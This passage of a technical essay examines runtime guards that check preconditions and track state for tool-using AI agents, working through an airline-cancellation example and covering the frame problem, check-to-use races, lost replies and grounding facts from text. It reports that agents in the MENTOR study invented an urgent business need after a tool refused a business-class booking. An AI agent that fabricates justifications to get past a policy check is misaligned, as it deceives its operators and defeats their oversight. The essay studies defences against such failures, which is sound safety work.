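A guard could use the same method. The constraint "no passenger loses a seat without agreeing to it" would cover `cancel` and any tool the airline later adds for changing flights or removing passengers. The author would not have to remember the condition for each tool, but would still have to think of the constraint. The recorded state would also have to include who the passengers are and what they have agreed to.

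### The same assumption in a guard

Suppose Mia has a third reservation, R3, which she booked five hours ago for herself and a colleague, Leo. Suppose also that the airline requires every adult passenger to agree before anyone cancels a shared booking, but the guard's author forgot to include this rule. The benchmark has no such rule, though a real airline might.

Mia asks to cancel R3. She owns the booking, nobody has flown, and it is less than 24 hours old, so every listed precondition holds. The guard allows the call, and the airline's function cancels both seats and refunds Mia, but Leo doesn't learn that his seat was cancelled until he gets to the airport.

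An abnormality condition does not help:

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(\mathit{cancel}(u,r), s) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Listed}(u,r,s) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathit{cancel}(u,r), s)$$

Here `Listed` stands for the three written conditions. The author never wrote that a second passenger makes a cancellation abnormal, so cancelling R3 counts as normal under circumscription, even if the recorded state includes Leo on the booking. Assuming normality therefore allows the exceptions that the author failed to foresee.

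A planner can make the same assumption with less harm. If it wrongly assumes that nothing will stop the car from starting, the engine doesn't start and the plan fails. When the guard wrongly assumes that cancelling R3 is normal, Leo loses his flight, and the guard's author gets no error message showing that a condition is missing.

This contrast has exceptions. A failed plan can have serious consequences. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) gives the example of tiny medical robots that cannot replan inside a patient's body. Conversely, a guard can often assume that executability conditions hold, because a well-built tool checks them. The assumption is dangerous for permission conditions that the tool doesn't check.

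If the guard instead treated every call as abnormal until shown to be normal, it would block every cancellation, including the legitimate one of R1, because no list of recorded facts can prove that no unlisted exception applies. A useful guard therefore has to stop checking at some point and assume that everything else is in order. The guard cannot later reconstruct a condition that the author left out, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also points out.

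### Blocking everything that is not permitted

Security engineers' standard response to incomplete lists is to deny by default. The author lists what the agent may do, and the guard blocks everything else.

Sankar and colleagues built their policy language this way. A *permit* marks an action as authorised, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks the action. A call can run only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid matches. This blocks unlisted actions, such as McCarthy's bridge, without anyone having to foresee their effects. In the team's prompt injection tests, 13% of the calls that the guard stopped during attacks used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

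Denying by default blocks only calls without a permit, so it does not help with the leaking boat. The agent needs a permit for `cancel` to do its job. If that permit has the three listed conditions, Mia's request satisfies it, so Leo's trouble comes from a permit that is too broad.

The author can narrow the permit, for example to reservations with a single passenger. This protects Leo even if the author never thought about his consent and only suspected that shared bookings might be different. But it also stops families from cancelling when everyone agrees. Narrowing also works only for differences the author thinks of, and a single-passenger booking could still be under investigation for fraud. The narrowest guard permits no changes at all. When Sankar and colleagues tested a read-only deployment, the agents lost most of their successes on legitimate tasks.

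A blocked call does less harm if a person can take over. The airline domain in He and colleagues' work includes a `transfer_to_human_agents` tool, so a guard could block the cancellation of a shared booking and direct the agent to pass the customer to staff. This resembles McCarthy's cautious program, which looks for more facts before acting. How narrow the permit should be then depends on how the staff time and delays compare with the harm of a wrongful cancellation.

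### Conditions written by experts

An expert can ask the airline's staff what a rule means and read each tool's code to see what it already checks, but this is a lot of work. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code to cover 43 tools in the benchmark's three domains. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them.

The expert's most dangerous error is to leave out a precondition, as with Leo's consent. Formal proofs don't reveal such omissions, as Sankar and colleagues note about their own guard.

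Experts can also write rules that are too strict, sometimes on purpose. Two of the team's rules went beyond the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls the guard blocked broke only those two. An overly strict rule is easier to discover than a missing one, because it leaves a record of blocked calls and may annoy customers.

A language model could review the expert's work. In *Text2World* (2025), a model that checked PDDL domains for errors such as missing preconditions was 55% accurate, close to chance. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. But that model compared each domain with a written description, and this comparison can't reveal a condition missing from both.

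### Conditions translated from policy text

A language model can also translate the airline's policy directly into formal rules, but it may drop a condition, misstate one, or add a rule that the policy doesn't support. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) lists ambiguous wording as a cause of incomplete and incorrect rules.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives the most relevant error rates. The researchers translated 714 sentences from documents about health records, course registration and conference management. For each sentence, a language model filled in a template recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under which condition. A grammar prevented malformed output, and an ordinary program converted the templates into a formal policy.

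All 714 outputs could be converted, and 95.7% were faithful to their sentences. The researchers graded the outputs themselves, with help from a language model and without seeing which system had produced each one. Outputs with minor problems, such as a slightly too general name, still counted as faithful, and 77.0% had no problems. Even a minor problem can matter for a guard, because a name that is too general may widen a permission.

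Of the 31 errors, 18 reduced a permission or duty to a statement that one thing contains another. Seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition. A dropped condition is especially dangerous in a permission, because the permission then applies in more situations than the policy allows.

In a second check, each rule was translated back into English, and a language model judged whether the original sentence stated it. This check and a few simple automatic tests flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

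Habib and colleagues then loaded the policies into the Policy Machine, an access control system from the US standards institute NIST, which cannot check conditions. For instance, if students may register only until registration closes, the exported rule lets them register at any time. This made 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) too broad. The language model had dropped a condition in only four sentences, so the limits of the target language, the difficulty that Ginsberg and Smith set aside, removed far more conditions. A stricter export left out every conditional permission, denying these by default so that the application could check them separately. It refused 23 of the 390 test requests that the first export had granted.

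Other studies find that output can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote PDDL problem files, which contain a task's objects, initial state and goal but no preconditions.

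| Study | Passed the format check | Passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues, access rules | 100% | 95.7% faithful |
| *Beyond Compilation*, Lean statements | 87.2% | 57.7% judged faithful |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | 76.3% | 9.7% of these solvable |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | 85.7% | 80.1% of these solvable |

A solvable problem file can still describe the wrong task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that files often passed every automatic check but matched the correct reference file less often. The pattern persisted with the much stronger models gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7.

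Translation is improving, however. *Beyond Compilation* used GPT-5.2 to grade translations by two newer models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of them, but a review classified only four of those as translation errors. Less restricted material remains harder to translate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of open-ended tasks in which the rate of errors in meaning was below 10%. Habib and colleagues' rate of 4.3% applies to single sentences, mostly about who may do what in a software system.

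Translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again can expose some errors even when there is no correct formula to compare against. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic. Each model then translated its formula back into English and the English into a new formula, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. A separate language model measured how far each rule had drifted from the original text, and the drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the solver's check as for rules that passed.

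Amrollahi and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove a translation correct. Suppose the airline's policy includes the consent rule, but the first translation drops it. The English version and the second formula then lack the rule too, so the two formulas agree, and both allow Mia to cancel R3. Comparing the English version with the original policy could reveal the omission. But if the airline never wrote the rule down because its staff take it for granted, even a perfect translation won't contain it.

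### Conditions learned from successful runs

A program can also infer preconditions from records of past actions. Stern and Juba designed a method for settings in which a failed action is unacceptable, so the program can't experiment. It learns only from successful runs, with the complete state recorded before and after each action.

The method relies on a simple observation. If an action succeeded while a fact was false, that fact cannot be a precondition. The true preconditions of action *a* must therefore be among the facts that held before every recorded use of it. With *s* for the state before an action and *s′* for the state after it,

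$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{(s,a,s')} s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigcup_{(s,a,s')} (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \mathrm{eff}(a)$$

The learned model requires every fact in the intersection on the left, even if some are there by coincidence. Its effects are only the changes that the runs show.

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it allows is possible and has the result the model predicts. They proved that their method always produces a safe model. The learned preconditions for an action include all the real ones, so the action can run whenever they are met. The model may miss an effect if the fact was already true before every recorded use of the action. But that fact is then one of the learned preconditions, so it is already true whenever the model allows the action, and the predicted result is still correct.

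Applied to three successful cancellations, the method might work like this:

| Run | Facts before the cancellation | Preconditions learned so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `owns`, `active`, `none_flown`, `booked_within_24h`, `one_passenger`, `paid_by_card` | all six |
| 2 | as in run 1, but paid by voucher | all except `paid_by_card` |
| 3 | as in run 1, but booked 30 hours earlier | `owns`, `active`, `none_flown`, `one_passenger` |

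Run 2 shows that the payment method doesn't matter. In run 3, an unguarded agent broke the 24-hour rule, and the airline's function cancelled the reservation anyway. The learner therefore drops `booked_within_24h` from the preconditions. This is correct for executability, because the function does work on older bookings. But a guard using the learned model would let Mia cancel R2 if she is its only passenger, even though the policy forbids it.

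The method therefore guarantees that every call the model allows will run as predicted, but not that the airline permits it. If a call succeeds when a condition is missing, the method drops that condition as unnecessary, even if the call broke the airline's rules. The same guard would block the cancellation of R3, but only because none of the three runs involved a second passenger. One successful cancellation of a shared booking, permitted or not, would remove the condition that blocks R3.

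If the learner used only runs that followed the policy, each permission condition would hold before every recorded use and so stay in the intersection, provided the recorded state includes it. But this works only if the conditions are joined by "and", as the method assumes. The benchmark allows cancellation on any one of four grounds. Suppose one customer cancels within 24 hours and another cancels later because the airline called off the flight. Both cancellations are permitted, but neither ground is present in both runs. The learner therefore drops both, and its model requires no ground for cancelling.

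The 2017 method also treats `cancel(Mia, R1)` and `cancel(Mia, R2)` as unrelated actions, so it learns nothing about one from the other. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, removed this limitation by learning preconditions for `cancel(u, r)` in general. The number of runs needed then depends on the size of the general model, not on the number of customers or reservations. In twelve domains from planning competitions, the method recovered the true model from at most two runs, though each could contain many actions.

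Juba and colleagues assume that the program sees the complete state and that actions have predictable effects. A later extension, *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), handles effects that depend on the situation but still requires preconditions to be joined by "and". Juba and colleagues also proved that, for grounded actions such as `cancel(Mia, R1)`, no other safe model consistent with the same runs allows more. Any learner that infers weaker preconditions from those runs therefore risks allowing an action that fails.

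A model learned from few runs tends to be too strict, but its extra conditions can be useful to an expert. For example, if `one_passenger` held before every past cancellation, the guard's author can ask the airline whether that was a coincidence or an unwritten rule.

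## Writing effects and keeping the recorded state current

Even a complete set of preconditions fails if the guard checks them against a wrong record. After each call, the guard updates its record from the effects listed in the model, so whoever writes those effects has to decide what the call changes and what it leaves unchanged.

### The frame problem

Stating what an action leaves unchanged proved hard in formal logic. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two statements: an object has colour *c* after someone paints it *c*, and it is at position *p* after someone moves it to *p*. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden, but only the position follows, because neither statement rules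 out that moving the object changed its colour.

Adding frame axioms, which are statements such as "moving an object does not change its colour", would fix this, but a model needs many of them. With *M* actions and *N* fluents there are *MN* action-fluent pairs, and most of them need an axiom because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. A model with 10 actions and 20 fluents has 200 pairs, so if each action changes two fluents, the author has to write 180 frame axioms. Each further action adds about 18 more.

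The airline agent has five tools and five fluents (`owns`, `active`, `none_flown`, `booked_within_24h` and `refund_due`), which make 25 tool-fluent pairs. Booking sets four of the fluents for the new reservation, cancelling changes two, and refunding changes one. The other 18 pairs each require a frame axiom.

The STRIPS convention, under which unlisted facts stay the same, replaces all 18. A program that follows it edits the facts an action changes and never examines the rest. But the convention is only a rule for editing a list of facts, and logicians also wanted formulas for proving what holds after a series of actions.

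### Successor state axioms

Ray Reiter published such formulas in 1991. His method organises the model by fluent instead of by action. For each fluent *F*, the author collects every way an action can make it true, written γ⁺, and every way an action can make it false, written γ⁻. One formula, the successor state axiom, then covers all the changes and all the non-changes:

$$F(\mathit{do}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \bigl(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\bigr)$$

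Here *do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The fluent holds afterwards exactly when *a* made it true, or when it already held and *a* did not make it false.

In the airline model, only `book` makes a reservation active and only `cancel` makes it inactive. If new(*s*) stands for the number that the airline will give to the next reservation, the axiom for "reservation *r* is active" is

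$$\mathrm{active}(r,\mathit{do}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \exists u,f\,\bigl(a=\mathrm{book}(u,f)\land r=\mathrm{new}(s)\bigr)\lor\bigl(\mathrm{active}(r,s)\land\neg\exists u\,(a=\mathrm{cancel}(u,r))\bigr)$$

Suppose R1 is active and the agent pays a refund on another reservation. The first half of the formula is false because the action is not a booking. The second half is true because R1 was active and the action does not cancel it, so R1 stays active. If the agent cancels R1 instead, both halves are false and R1 becomes inactive. The formula therefore works without a separate axiom stating that refunds leave reservations active.

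A model with 20 fluents needs 20 of these axioms instead of nearly 200 frame axioms. An author who adds an action edits only the axioms for the fluents that the action changes.

In the encyclopedia entry, Murray Shanahan judges the technical frame problem to be "more-or-less solved", by several methods. Philosophers have not settled the wider question of how a robot could ever establish that it has updated its record of everything its action affected. Shanahan gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard and records the cup's new location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

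### What the axiom takes for granted

The axiom for `active` is correct only if nothing besides `book` and `cancel` can make a reservation active or inactive. In Reiter's formalism, a situation is a sequence of actions, so the starting facts and that sequence determine everything that is true later. The guard uses the agent's trace as the sequence. But staff, gate scanners, other customers and overnight programs also change the airline's database, and the trace doesn't include what they do.

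Adding those actions to the model would not be enough. Even if an operator for a gate scan lists the scan's effects correctly, the guard can apply them only if it receives a report that the scan took place.

Some facts change even when nobody does anything. Mia booked R1 at 20:00 on 14 May, so `booked_within_24h(R1)` becomes false just after 20:00 on 15 May, even though the database hasn't changed. A guard that stored this fact as true on the afternoon of 15 May would allow a late cancellation that evening. Storing the booking time instead, and comparing it with the clock at every check, prevents this error.

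Other changes are harder to deal with. In the next four cases, the guard correctly applies the right rule to its record, but the agent still breaks the rule.

### Someone else changes the reservation

Suppose Mia has not cancelled R1 yet and contacts the airline by chat on the day of her trip:

| Time | Event | Guard's record |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The agent looks up R1 and calls `check_flown(R1)` | `none_flown(R1)` |
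| 15:20 | Mia boards the first of two flights, and a gate scanner updates the database | `none_flown(R1)` |
| 16:30 | Mia lands, returns to the same chat and asks to cancel | `none_flown(R1)` |
| 16:31 | The agent proposes `cancel(Mia, R1)` and the guard allows it | `refund_due(R1)` |

Mia has now flown half the trip and is owed a full refund. The policy forbids this cancellation, and the guard's condition for it was correct.

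Agents do act on outdated information. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. In 89 of them, the agent had lost track of the state of the work or of earlier constraints. One agent relied on a documentation file that was eight days out of date and tried to overwrite a working production system. Because the sample includes only failures that users chose to report, it can't show how often agents fail this way.

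### A change between the check and the call

A guard can avoid the first failure by reading the database again just before each call, but the database can still change in the short gap between the read and the call. Suppose Mia cancelled R1 in time and is due a refund, and she has chats open with two agents. The airline's `refund` function pays whatever amount the call specifies.

1. The first guard reads the database, finds `refund_due(R1)` and allows `refund(Mia, R1)`.
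2. The second guard reads the database, finds the same fact and allows the same call.
3. The first call pays Mia and clears the refund.
4. The second call pays Mia again.

Both guards read accurate data from the live database, but that data can change before the action runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and it has been a known problem in operating systems for decades. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers on the problem in agents.

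One of the two is *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which examined 66 tasks from an existing benchmark in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. Nobody was attacking the tasks, so this count shows only how many were exposed. Merging pairs of tools into single ones cut the time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the language model no longer had to run between the two steps. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage exposed plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.

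The other paper concerns agents that operate a web browser. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a web page offers no way to check something and act on it in a single step. An agent may decide to buy because a price is under the user's limit, and the page may update the price before the click. Their defence watches the page for changes and checks again immediately before acting. This shortens the time between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but the page can still change in that time.

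### A call with an unknown outcome

Suppose the airline forbids booking the same customer twice on the same flights, and the guard's record has no such booking for Mia. The agent calls `book(Mia, f)`. The airline's system creates reservation R4 and charges her card, but the reply gets lost and the host program reports a timeout. The guard adds a call's effects to its record only after a success message, so it never records R4. When the agent tries again, the guard finds no earlier booking and allows the call, and Mia pays for two seats.

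Applying the effects after a timeout would be no safer. A `cancel` call that never reached the airline would still put `refund_due(R1)` into the record, and the guard would then allow a refund on a reservation that Mia can still use. After a timeout, the guard should treat the affected facts as unknown and block calls that depend on them until a fresh read shows whether they are true. Even that read can come too early, while the airline's system is still processing the first call.

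A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the guard attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. A service that supports these keys carries out each numbered request only once. According to *Atomix* (2026), workflow systems already rely on these keys, along with compensating actions that try to undo a finished step.

### Side effects missing from the model

Mia booked R2 30 hours ago, so the guard will not let the agent cancel it. Suppose R2 is her outbound trip, R1 is her return, and the airline's system links them, so that when either reservation ends, the system ends the other too. The agent proposes `cancel(Mia, R1)`, and the guard allows the call because every precondition holds. The airline's system cancels R1 and then R2. Mia has lost R2, which the agent was not allowed to cancel, and the guard's record still lists it as active.

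R2 is the spoon in the cup. Indirect effects of this kind give rise to the ramification problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that follows from an action's direct effects. An author who knows about the link can extend the axiom, so that R2 stops being active under either of two conditions:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{active}}^{-}(r): \quad \exists u\,(a=\mathrm{cancel}(u,r)) \;\lor\; \exists u,q\,\bigl(a=\mathrm{cancel}(u,q)\land\mathrm{linked}(q,r,s)\bigr)$$

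This keeps the record accurate, but the guard would still allow the call. To block it, either the precondition of `cancel` must also require that every linked reservation may be cancelled, or the guard must test the predicted result against a general constraint, as in Ginsberg and Smith's approach. Neither helps an author who doesn't know about the link. Database triggers, small programs that run automatically when a record changes, are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the tool's description.

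### Predicting the state from effects

The easiest way to maintain a record is to trust the action model completely. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. Its record has five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. A program of about 250 lines goes through a language model's plan step by step, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects to the record. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and be holding nothing.

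Checking a whole plan takes 0.008 milliseconds. Across 38 tasks and four language models, the program blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met. For a planner with no other checks, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The simulator's verdict does not depend on the program's rules, so enforcing those rules did not guarantee this gain. The gains were smaller for planners that were already more structured, and could be due to chance.

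The simulator suits this method because nobody else moves things in the kitchen. On a real robot, a potato might slip out of the gripper after a successful grasp. The record would still list it as held, because only listed effects change the fields. Predicted state is useful for checking a plan before anything runs, since it gives the guard the facts that the agent's own steps should have produced, but it prevents none of the four failures.

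### Recording what the tools return

A guard can also wait for each tool's result before it updates the record. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a precondition and also a postcondition *Q*, which decides whether the guard accepts the tool's result *r*:

$$S_{k+1} = \begin{cases}\mathrm{Update}(S_k, r) & \text{if } r \text{ satisfies } Q\\ S_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

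On a benchmark of tasks with live services, the checks rejected 29.4% of calls. Preconditions accounted for 17.6 percentage points, most often because the language model had invented a value such as a file number. Postconditions accounted for the other 11.8, and in about half of those cases the service had reported success but returned an empty result. With GPT-5.2, average success was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions, so checking results contributed more to task success than checking calls. Liu and colleagues did not measure forbidden actions.

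The "otherwise" line of the rule is risky for tools that change something, because rejecting a tool's result does not undo its action. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service returns the temperature but leaves out the humidity. The result fails the postcondition, so the record stays as it was and the program asks a second weather service, which does no harm. But if a booking tool created R4 and returned a confirmation with one field missing, the same procedure would leave R4 out of the record and try another booking tool.

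ToolGate also keeps accepted facts in its record without checking whether they have since changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static and may not reflect services whose data fluctuates.

### Reading the live state before each call

The third approach stores almost nothing. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for coding agents that identifies the conditions a proposed call depends on and uses read-only tests to see whether they hold. If the agent proposes running a script called `reproduce.py`, the checker tests whether that file exists in the current folder. If the script imports a function from a module, the checker tests whether the module defines it.

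On 2,508 human-labelled actions, 94.0% of the checker's warnings were correct, and it caught 72.2% of the calls that rested on a false assumption. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, while language models given the same job took at least 14 seconds and were less accurate. In 79 tasks where the checker had found such a call, blocking it reduced the agent's working time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the tasks with or without blocking.

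Of the 390 bad calls that got through, Shan and colleagues trace only 13 to the step that reads the environment. In most of the others, the checker failed to identify what the call assumed or could not reconstruct the code it needed to analyse. Reading the current state is comparatively easy once someone has specified which facts to read, and for permission conditions, whoever writes the condition must specify them.

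StateMirror also lets a call pass when it cannot determine whether an assumption holds. This is sensible for executability conditions, since a missing file produces an error anyway. A guard for `cancel` should instead block the call if it cannot reach the flight records.

Re-reading would have stopped the cancellation at 16:31, and Sankar and colleagues' guard also works from snapshots of the backend. Re-reading adds at least one read per call, and each read may be slow if the data is in another company's system. It also doesn't prevent the race between two chats.

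### Versions, conditions and transactions

To close that race, the database must do the check and the change together. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several ways of doing this in a real PostgreSQL database. They used sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a user a role, and had another program make a change timed to cause the race. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, while others were harmless.

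A guard that read the data, checked it and then wrote separately produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of the trials, exactly as many as having no guard at all. Every method that joined the check to the write produced none, but the methods differed in how many safe operations they blocked:

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| nothing in the whole database has changed | 100% |
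| the record's version number has not changed | 80% |
| the safety conditions still hold | 0% |

Version numbers are easy to use, because the guard needs to know only that something changed. If an employee adds a meal preference to R1 after the agent has looked it up, the version goes up, the database refuses the cancellation, and the agent has to start again. Checking the conditions themselves avoids this. For `cancel`, the whole rule fits into one statement:

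```
UPDATE reservations
SET active = false, refund_due = true
WHERE id = 'R1' AND owner = 'Mia'
  AND active AND none_flown
  AND booked_at >= now() - interval '24 hours';
```

The database checks the conditions on the same record that it changes. If the gate scanner updates the record first, no record matches and the statement changes nothing. The time can't be outdated either, because the statement reads the clock when it runs.

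The added time is small. The median was 0.10 milliseconds for a version check and 0.19 for a check of the conditions. A serializable transaction, in which the database guarantees the same result as if transactions had run one after another, took 0.68 milliseconds and had to retry whenever the record changed during the transaction. Transactions are worth the extra time when a rule depends on several records. For example, checking whether Mia already has a booking on the same flights requires looking at more than one reservation.

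Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the language model supplies the version number. On average, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. For the small model Phi-4-mini, the figure was 14.7%, and 43.7% of its proposals contained a different version number from the one it was given. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the version that the other program's change had just created, so the database accepted the write. When the host program stored the version itself, there were no unsafe writes. The guard should take version numbers from its own reads for the same reason it ignores Mia's account of when she booked.

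Joining the check to the write does not fix an incomplete rule. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions did not cover, and the guard that checked conditions allowed all five. A database transaction also cannot include a bank transfer or an email. For the refund, the author can have the database clear `refund_due(R1)` first and let only the session that cleared it contact the bank. Mia then cannot be paid twice, but if the program crashes between those two steps, she is not paid until a person notices.

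### Comparing the result with the predicted effects

None of these methods catches the cancellation of R2, because everything the guard checked about R1 was true. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that compares what a call actually changed with what the application had approved. In the paper's running example, the application approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", but a database trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved, and the call reports success.

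EffectMatch runs the call inside a transaction and, before committing, compares all the changes, including those made by triggers, with the approved list. It commits the transaction if the two match exactly and undoes all the changes if they differ. If it cannot establish that it has seen every change, it does not count the call as successful and stops the work that depends on it. The approval is valid for only one execution and one version of the state, so it does not cover a retry and lapses after a relevant change.

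The effects in a symbolic action model could serve as the approved list. For `cancel(Mia, R1)`, the listed effects are that R1 becomes inactive and a refund becomes due on it. The database reports a third change, to R2, so the transaction rolls back. The guard's author did not have to know that the reservations were linked, because the guard tests the frame assumption, that nothing else changes, on every call.

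On 206 public tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect one that Zhang and colleagues tried. For twelve business tasks, they wrote the approved changes independently, from the request and the starting data, and injected faults in 39 combinations. The system rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions.

The method requires someone to list every permitted change, including those a trigger makes on purpose, or the system will reject valid calls. The system must also cover or block every route by which a call could make a lasting change, and it refuses to run the call if it finds a route it cannot classify. It can often detect a mismatch in effects outside the database only after they have happened. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds back external effects such as messages, which cannot be recalled, until the whole task has passed its checks. This does not work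 when an agent needs a reply to a message before it can continue the task.

### Which remedy removes which failure

| Remedy | Earlier change by others | Change between check and call | Unknown outcome | Unlisted side effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict state from effects | no | no | no | no | almost none |
| Re-read before each call | yes | smaller gap | only once the first call has finished | visible afterwards | extra reads and delay |
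| Tie approval to a version | yes | yes, if the write checks the version | stops a repeated update, not a repeated booking | no | blocks after harmless changes |
| Check and act in one transaction | yes | yes, within the database | a retry sees the first call's result | no | database access, waiting and retries |
| Attach an idempotency key | no | no | yes | no | support from each service |
| Compare changes before commit | no | no | halts further work | yes | full list of allowed changes, control of every route |

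No single row covers all four failures, so a guard for the airline agent needs several of them combined. The conditional update handles the gate scan, idempotency keys handle the lost booking reply, and a comparison before commit protects R2. How much of this is worth building depends on the action. For a seat preference, re-reading is probably enough, because an occasional mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

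The choice also depends on who controls the tool. An airline can write its rule into the update statement, which makes `cancel` a self-enforcing tool. A company whose agent uses another firm's booking service can't change that service's database. Unless the service accepts version numbers or conditions with a request, the guard can only re-read the state and act quickly, and the state can still change before the request takes effect.

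## Turning text and observations into facts

The conditional update for `cancel` works because the airline's database has a field for every fact the rule uses. Other rules depend on facts the database doesn't record, such as whether a passenger agreed to a cancellation, whether a trip is urgent, or whether a photo shows a damaged suitcase. Before the guard can check such a rule, some process has to turn a message or an image into a symbol such as `agreed(Leo, R3)`. Computer scientists call this step grounding.

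A precondition check is only as reliable as the grounding process, which decides which facts are recorded as true. Suppose the airline has added Leo's consent to the preconditions, so the rule is complete. If the grounding process wrongly records that Leo agreed, the guard finds every required fact and allows the cancellation, and Leo still loses his seat.

### An invented urgent reason

Sometimes the agent supplies the false fact itself. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a company travel manual that forbids business class on flights shorter than six hours unless there is an urgent business need. In one task, a user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight without mentioning any urgency. The booking tool rejects the agent's first attempt and returns a message that business class requires an urgent need. Agents without a guard often tried again with a need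 they had made up.

The tool checks the rule, but it takes the decisive fact from an argument that the agent writes. It therefore enforces only that the agent says there is an urgent need. The error message makes this worse by showing the agent what to claim.

Anand and colleagues ran this task 20 times with each of several guards. Progent's rules checked only that the travel class was one of the allowed values, so they caught neither the business-class request nor the invented reason. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked the invented reason in ten runs and allowed it in two. MENTOR, the team's own shield, accepts an urgent reason only if the user's request contains one. The agent invented an urgent reason in one of the MENTOR runs, and the shield blocked the call.

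### Ranking the sources of a fact

Leo's consent could reach the guard in at least five ways, listed here from the most to the least reliable:

| Source | How the guard learns that Leo agreed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database field | The booking system stores his agreement | Someone sets the field wrongly, or it is outdated |
| Signed user action | Leo logs in and presses a button for this cancellation | Someone has stolen his account |
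| Text returned by a tool | A mailbox search finds "Leo here, fine by me" | Anyone can send that email |
| A model's reading of dialogue or images | A model reads the chat with Mia and concludes that everyone agrees | The model misreads the chat, or Mia is wrong |
| The agent's own assertion | The agent adds `all_agreed=true` to its call | Nothing outside the agent supports it |

The order of the top two depends on which fact is being established. The airline's own record is the best evidence of when Mia booked, but a fresh confirmation from Leo is better evidence of his consent than a field that someone filled in last year. A field is also no more reliable than whoever can write to it. If the agent can add notes to a reservation, a note that Leo agreed is still just the agent's assertion.

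A guard can keep track of where each value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system that labels every value with its sources *O* and a trust level τ. When a program combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and the lower trust level:

$$O = O_1 \cup O_2, \qquad \tau = \min(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

A summary of Leo's booking record and an unverified email is therefore only as trusted as the email, and copying the summary into another tool doesn't raise its trust level. Each argument of a tool call has a minimum trust level, and the system blocks the call if any value falls below its minimum.

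*SecureGARD* (2026) has a stricter rule: neither the agent's claims nor untrusted free text can establish a fact. *Agents as Software* (2026) requires evidence from the trace to justify each precondition. It also gives every fact a lifetime as well as a source, because later events can make a fact untrue, as boarding did for `none_flown(R1)`.

### MENTOR's labeler

A guard that ignores all free text can't enforce the travel manual, because the user's request and some tool results arrive only as text. MENTOR uses a separate language model, the labeler, to read them. The labeler has two tasks.

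Before the agent's first call, the labeler turns the user's request into one or more events with a fixed format. The formal specification lists the possible events and their arguments, with a plain-language instruction for extracting each argument. A request for a business-class trip becomes:

`request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`

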